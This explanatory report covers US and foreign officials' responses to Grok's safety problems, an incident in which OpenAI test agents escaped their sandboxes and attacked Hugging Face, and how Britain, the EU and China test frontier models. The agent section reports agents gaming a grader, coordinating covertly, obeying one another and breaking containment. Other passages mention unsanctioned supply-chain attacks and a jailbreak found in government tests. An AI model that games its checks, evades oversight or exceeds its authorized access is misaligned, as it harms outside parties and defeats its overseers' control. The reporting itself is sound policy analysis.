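House Democrats wrote to GSA in the summer of 2025. On August 28, a coalition of more than 30 advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to stop agencies from buying or using Grok. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned the $200 million contract, citing concerns about misinformation, access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk was profiting improperly from his time in government (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

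The coalition wrote again after the GSA deal and a third time in February 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. It mainly argued that the administration was breaking its own rules, both the neutrality requirement in Trump's "woke AI" order and budget office memos that tell agencies to drop systems whose risks they can't reduce. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* noted that Musk himself had called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

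The neutrality argument is good, since praise for Hitler is clearly not neutral. The risk argument is weaker legally, because the agencies themselves judge whether they can reduce a risk. GSA could reply that it had tested Grok and found a safe way to use it.

Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA "rigorously" evaluates frontier models, had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule. In his statement, he did not dispute the critical report's findings. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok, but he did not address the warnings.

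On March 15, Warren (2026) asked Secretary of War Hegseth for the classified-use agreement, an explanation of how the Pentagon had dealt with the NSA and GSA findings, and details of any testing it had done. Her account of those findings came from the Journal, so the letter does not independently confirm them. Her question about testing was the right one, because good results on the government version of Grok would have addressed much of the criticism. The Pentagon went ahead with the rollout.

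### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. Both had blocked Grok by the time Britain opened its investigation, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. The blocks were temporary. A block doesn't stop someone abroad from altering a person's photograph, but it puts immediate pressure on the company.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Under the Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to block a site. The investigation does not cover xAI, according to an Ofcom statement summarized in MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The act mainly concerns what people encounter on a platform. If someone used a standalone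 chatbot to undress a colleague in a photograph and kept the image private, Ofcom would have little power to investigate the chatbot's maker.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as still open, with no provisional findings. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom said the flaw had no direct connection to the reports about Grok. It then paused the child-access part of the case to focus on illegal content, and promised another update before the end of the year.

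In September 2025, the European Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. On January 26, 2026, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The main questions in the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) are whether X properly dealt with the risks of adding Grok to its service and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so.

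The second question should be fairly easy to answer, because it only requires checking whether X sent such a report. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that X should have included Grok, although X could argue that Grok is a separate service.

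The Commission had still not reached a decision when she wrote on December 3. Ten months is not unusually long for such a case, since the Commission's earlier investigation of X took two years. That investigation, which was unrelated to Grok's images, ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine over matters such as misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department.

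The EU also amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and is too new to have produced results. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one against X. But the Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, not small nudification apps, so the ban is useful even if the Commission wins its case against X.

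### Why buyers and regulators reacted differently

The agencies and regulators responded differently partly because they have different legal powers. Ofcom and the Commission have a duty to police what people do with a photo editor on X, whereas GSA and the Pentagon don't. The same division appeared within the United States, where state attorneys general opened formal investigations over the images, according to Warren's letter, while federal buyers carried on.

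The government buyers who carried on with Grok had the power to stop, and a customer can act much faster than a regulator. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on February 27, GSA promptly removed the company from its purchasing schedule and from USAi, a site where federal employees can try out different models. Also on February 27, the Journal published the warnings about Grok, but GSA kept Grok on the schedule. The warnings had some influence at a lower level, since Grok was not available on USAi at the time, largely because of safety concerns.

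The kind of harm may also have mattered. An officer who uses Grok to summarize supply reports is unlikely to use it to undress people in photos, so a buyer could reasonably see the images as a problem for X. This would help explain why the July posts, which did less harm to private individuals, delayed a federal deal and the images apparently did not. But it doesn't explain why officials went ahead despite the internal findings about manipulation and data poisoning, which directly concerned government work.

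The Pentagon's wish for several suppliers is well documented. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one company. This need was urgent in February 2026 because the Pentagon was about to expel Anthropic, and neither Google nor OpenAI yet had approval for classified work. xAI was available and had accepted all lawful uses. This explanation is less convincing for GSA, which already had offers from several developers when the White House asked for Grok.

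Political ties are a more likely explanation there. Gruenbaum's email is direct evidence that the White House intervened for xAI, although it does not give the reason. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, saw the resulting deal as a sign that Trump and Musk were reconciling. The Justice Department's later support for X suggests continued goodwill, but it came too late to explain the purchases. At the Pentagon, the evidence for favoritism is weaker, because xAI got its contract only weeks after the two men had fallen out. However, Warren quotes an NBC News report in which a former defense employee said that xAI was a late addition and lacked the usual track record.

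The comparison with Anthropic suggests that a supplier's terms mattered more to the Pentagon than its safety record. The NSA's review had found security problems in Grok that it did not find in Claude, yet the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. By then the review was more than a year old, and both companies had released new models. But if officials thought the review was out of date, they could have ordered a new one before allowing Grok into classified systems, and neither Parnell nor Gruenbaum mentioned one in their statements.

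## How did officials respond when AI agents broke out of test environments?

AI agents carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test them in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting the outside world.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that lets people share AI models and data online. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or told them to attack the company. Four sets of officials responded, mostly with powers lawmakers had designed for products, advertising or ordinary nuisances.

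### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to break into a piece of software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

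Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic grader to check how they got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader never made that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

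OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely agrees. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also blamed its training, which had rewarded some forms of cheating. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

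The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI said its customers' data and services were unaffected. The known damage was small given how much access the agents had, perhaps because they were only trying to pass a test.

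METR's account deserves more trust than OpenAI's, but it has limits. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for its experiments. Its investigators had access to more than 1,000 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, but had to rely on AI agents they described as often unreliable to read much of the material. OpenAI chose the period METR could study and could remove nonpublic information from METR's report. METR said the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

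OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services. The company repaired it and resumed testing.

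OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers, including monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which one of its recent models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. UK AISI had also lost control of agents in one of its own evaluations. These incidents support the companies' argument that the problem is industry-wide, but they don't excuse ignoring an alarm.

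### The White House: private talks, then a demand for notice

The White House first tried persuasion, which required no legal authority because it did not force companies to act. On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. The companies were offering ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

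The unpublished testing framework, which White House staff had shown developers the day before, was poorly suited to the problem. It is meant to measure how well a model can hack, and the Hugging Face attack happened while a developer was running that kind of test. Trump's order does not provide for officials to inspect a developer's sandbox.

By October the administration was less patient. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the new Super Intelligence Force had announced an industry-wide mandate to give notice of incidents and fix them immediately. It was responding to Anthropic's reported "fraudulent" use of government systems. A task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, so officials would have to enforce the mandate some other way, such as through federal contracts or existing law.

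### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, which allows it to act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if no statute mentions AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

On October 14, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency had earlier said its investigation began in the summer. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC uses such subpoenas to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they are not findings that a company broke the law.

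The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC might build a case around deceptive statements. The agents harmed Hugging Face and some of its customers, but it would be hard to show that they injured ordinary ChatGPT or Claude users. However, if a company falsely told those users that it tested its models under strict control, that statement could be deceptive wherever the failure happened.

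On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors the same day. The company had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

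Anthropic's complaint about scrutiny has some support. OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack, but the FTC confirmed only that it had demanded testimony from people at Anthropic. However, a spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands, without naming the companies. The agency planned to send demands to more organizations. As of early December, it had not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of a violation.

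### California's lawsuit

State officials had been preparing for a legal fight since the summer. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, Park reported for the news site Forkast. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, repeated the coalition's claim that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. That claim is misleading because the model behind most of the attack was internal, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

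California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. He relied on a law that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and another that covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. For example, a town can complain about a factory's smoke without buying the factory's products.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's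 office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's own report supports much of this, particularly the missed warnings and the lack of monitors. The company's best defense is that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through unknown flaws. It could also argue that no one expected hundreds of agents to organize themselves. But its staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet weeks earlier, so some kind of escape was foreseeable by July, even if the scale of this one was not.

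The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI found out roughly a week after the agents first broke in.

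OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Before the suit, the company had also paused some training and kept its largest planned run of a key training stage on hold.

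Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading promise as a violation by each defendant, a million customers would bring the total to as much as $5 billion.

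The court order could matter more than either sum because a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. The case has only just begun, and the allegations have not been proven.

### The European Commission

The Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed this in October at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

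On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Officials had also asked whether the incidents affected organizations inside the EU, according to 界面's Chinese account of the report, *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026). Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision could slip to January and that neither company had commented publicly on the planned cases.

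Two days later, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any formal probes would be the first under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and could lead to fines.

### Does the law reach into the laboratory?

California is treating OpenAI roughly like a carmaker sued after its prototype crashes through a test track's fence into a neighbor's house. The neighbor can sue even though the prototype is not yet on sale. The Commission is working with something closer to the safety rules for cars on sale, which may not apply to a prototype.

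Criminal law is not much help either. American hacking law applies mainly to people who intentionally break into computers, and no person appears to have intended this attack.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. One argument that it doesn't is that the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before that point. OpenAI's internal model seems to fit both descriptions. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since researchers could hardly experiment if every unfinished model had to meet the requirements for a finished product.

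The opposing argument is that the Commission regulates the company as well as the individual model. Developers of the most capable models on the EU market must assess and reduce serious risks from those models' development, not just from their sale or use. The act therefore requires some care inside the laboratory, at least with models that the developers also sell.

The involvement of a released model in the attack strengthens this argument. OpenAI's internal model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI acknowledged that they copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company had released GPT-5.6 on July 9, two days before the break-in. If it was already selling the model in Europe, it can't easily describe the whole incident as research on an unreleased system. It could reply that the agents in the test ran with fewer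 safeguards than the product and were effectively a research version.

The act also says that its research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase more naturally describes a trial that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory than a test like OpenAI's, in which agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was trying to keep them contained.

Timing could cause another dispute. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Its position may be stronger if it concentrates on how the companies secure and monitor their models now. Virkkunen's description of the questions suggests that officials are interested in those practices as well as what happened in July.

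The exemption probably protects OpenAI's internal model considered alone. It is much less likely to protect everything the company did, because GPT-5.6 was a commercial product and a developer's security practices affect all its models. No court has ruled on this yet.

### Was disclosure punished?

On July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI announced its part in the attack. About a week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive had called for "radical transparency" and wanted the hack's details released for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

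In its July update, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of similar behavior by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation was still under way, so the statement may have been honest, but it was much too reassuring. A month later, the company described agents getting past their restrictions as early as May.

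OpenAI became far more open in August, when it published a full technical report and let METR's investigators into its offices for a total of six days. But investigators later wanted much more than it had volunteered. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to California. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of the full set, and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

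The count of 80 is limited evidence by itself, because it doesn't show how many incidents reached outside computers and because a company that looks harder for misbehaving agents will find more of them. Officials who judged developers by the number of incidents they admitted would favor those that never looked. Separating the serious incidents from the trivial ones requires the details that California says OpenAI withheld.

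Disclosure helped investigators choose their targets. METR found incidents at all the major companies, but the FTC first subpoenaed the two whose disclosures had drawn the most attention, and the Commission is questioning the same two. California then used OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents against the company. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that disclosing less is safer.

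However, Bonta sued OpenAI over how it ran its tests and what he considers misleading promises about them, not for being candid, and he cites its secrecy as an aggravating factor. Silence also would not have hidden the main attack, since Hugging Face had found the intrusion and announced it first. A company is more tempted to stay silent when an agent misbehaves inside its own network or when the victim never notices.

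METR's investigators wrote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but the admission shows a weakness of voluntary investigations, since a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. These inquiries would be more useful than a bare count because investigators would look for the motives behind an agent's behavior and how training produced them. The legal risk would remain, however, because prosecutors and regulators could demand the records.

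American aviation law reduces a similar conflict. Airlines must report accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with or without their consent. People who sue for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A comparable rule for AI would give developers less reason to fear an honest investigation while leaving them liable for carelessness. The White House's October mandate requires prompt notice but doesn't include this protection. If developers expect every notice to be used against them in court, they will have a strong incentive to define "incident" as narrowly as they can.

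## How do Britain, the European Union and China test and restrain frontier models?

Britain has experienced testers but no law that requires a developer to let them test its models. The European Union has a law with large fines but only a few dozen people to enforce it. China requires an assessment before a chatbot is released to the public, and much of that assessment concerns politics.

| | Britain | European Union | China |
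|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | UK AISI | Mostly the developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office may run its own tests | The developer or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator |
| When | Often before release, and again afterwards | Before release and for as long as the model is on the market | Before a service opens to the public |
| Access | Whatever the developer offers | Up to the model's weights, if the AI Office demands them | The service itself, plus details of training data and algorithms on request |
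| What the public sees | Many of the results | Very little so far | The names of registered services |
| After a bad result | Advice to the developer and to ministers | Required changes, withdrawal from the market, fines | No registration, or suspension of the service |

### Britain: testing by invitation

Rishi Sunak's government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It did so because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", Sunak says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI gets £66 million a year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

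The institute's staff and funding help explain why companies give it access to their models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had made alarming claims about its own product, so it benefited from having a credible outsider check them.

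UK AISI also has working agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but they are all voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and they think its early access to models is under threat.

It cannot stop a release either. If its testers find something dangerous, they can tell the developer, warn ministers and publish their findings. In June its red team made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The decision to release the model was still Anthropic's alone, and Anthropic released it, perhaps reasonably.

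UK AISI's recent publications don't suggest that it goes easy on the companies whose goodwill it depends on. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will later install) more often than the company's earlier models. In October, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during one of the institute's own tests. However, outsiders still can't tell what the institute chose to leave out of its publications.

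Some of its work is on safeguards that might survive in a model anyone can download. Another October study looked at open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but it might not last if someone trained the model further. This is a serious limit, because anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge can download the model and train it further.

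The British government is also a customer or potential customer of the developers. It signed memoranda of understanding on using AI models in public services with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum also included a promise to share more technical information with UK AISI, so it covered the company as both a supplier and a subject of testing. Neither memorandum is a binding contract, but both give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Planning to run public services on a model also gives the government a reason to find its flaws.

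Pressure to give the institute legal powers grew during the autumn. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced security measures that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of a power to stop a model.

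The government has so far declined to fill those two gaps. On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

### The European Union: duties for the developer

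The AI Act puts most of the testing on the developer. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual capabilities could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. *Article 55* gives the developers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and this has to include attacking it to find weaknesses.
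- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that come from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

The act does not specify how to do any of this. A developer can use the voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, and one that hasn't signed it must show the Commission another adequate method. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Musk's company signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed nothing. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as the others but no agreed way to prove it has met them.

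Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a safety framework before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The framework sets out when they will run evaluations, which risks they will look for and who is responsible. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often, since few organizations can test a frontier model well.

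A developer has to notify the Commission when it knows it is building a model of this kind, but it doesn't need approval before selling the model.

### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can start by demanding documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the act lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of 60 scientists can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert.

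The procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give it broad access to models. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the test questions stay secret from the developer. UK AISI and CAISI can ask for the same things but cannot require them.

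If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. Under *Article 93* it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring a request can lead to a fine. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The Commission can issue an interim order keeping a model off the market before it opens a formal case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. Such an order is the closest European equivalent to the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5. However, a capable model with a newly discovered jailbreak does not necessarily breach the act.

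Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion refused to let the AI Office evaluate its model, it could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

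These are maximums. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. It can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Whether the EU has used its powers

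The Commission has used only the mildest of its enforcement powers. Stanciuc reported that when reporters asked about the escaped agents in early December, a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had announced no fine, recall or compulsory evaluation of a general-purpose model under the act.

This restraint is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. Talks can fix a problem quickly, but the public can't see whether they do, because information that developers hand over under Article 55 is confidential and the AI Office has published nothing comparable to UK AISI's reports on particular models.

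Staffing also constrains the EU's AI Office. According to Soares, the office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. UK AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more technical staff than those two teams combined. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that would still leave the office short of the 160 supervisors that the organization Pour Demain recommended it have by 2030.

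The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the AI Office to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Four months have passed, but that is a short time for a case of this kind, and a hasty first decision that the court struck down would set a worse tone than a slow one.

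### China: an assessment before release

Of the three, only China requires a public chatbot to pass a government check before release. The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies put into force in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt.

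The company first assesses its own model or hires someone to do it. It then files the results with the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration and registers the service if officials are satisfied. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were asking models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping.

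TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, describes what the company has to test and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. China turned the document into a recommended national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

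The 2024 document requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third contains at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer can't pass by making it avoid every question about China.

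The third test limits excessive caution, which is a good idea that the European rules lack. No official in the Fable 5 dispute seems to have measured such caution. The pass mark for the first test is low by comparison. An attacker who wants to build a weapon needs only one useful answer, yet a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

The assessment is also a poor guide to frontier risks, because it tests a model's answers rather than its capabilities. A model that could break into a company's network would pass if it answered the questions properly. TC260-003 tells developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers but sets no tests for them. The dangers it names include models that deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

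Those dangers have become more prominent in official guidance. The same standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the spread of risks through open-source models, and the possibility that people lose control of AI. But it is advisory, and developers don't need to meet a threshold for hacking or biology before they release a model.

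The 2023 measures regulate services, so they also seem not to cover a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, it said the decision was its own.

A company that breaks the rules may get a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. The measures leave most fines to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, whose maximum fine rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in January 2026. That is a small amount for a large technology company, so the power to keep a service closed matters more. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of registered services (346 by March 2025) but not their test results, so outsiders can't see which models failed or why.

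### How allies reacted when Washington cut them off

All these arrangements assume that the government testing or regulating a model can get access to it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department's directive barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

The practical loss was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the new model. Those pilots can't have got very far before they ended.

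The precedent worried allied politicians more. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and Finnish, German and British politicians made similar complaints (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

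Before the US export directive, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use the earlier Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). In early June the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, but the directive overrode that agreement within days.

Just Security pointed out that the Trump administration had made Anthropic do something to allied governments that the administration's own national security memorandum, issued a week earlier, prohibited any supplier from doing to the American military.

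Britain and the EU first tried to get exemptions. By June 22 the Trump administration was reportedly unwilling to restore British access (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the controls for a list of American companies and agencies. The allies' lobbying seems to have achieved little, and most foreign users waited until Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1.

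### Attempts to depend less on American models

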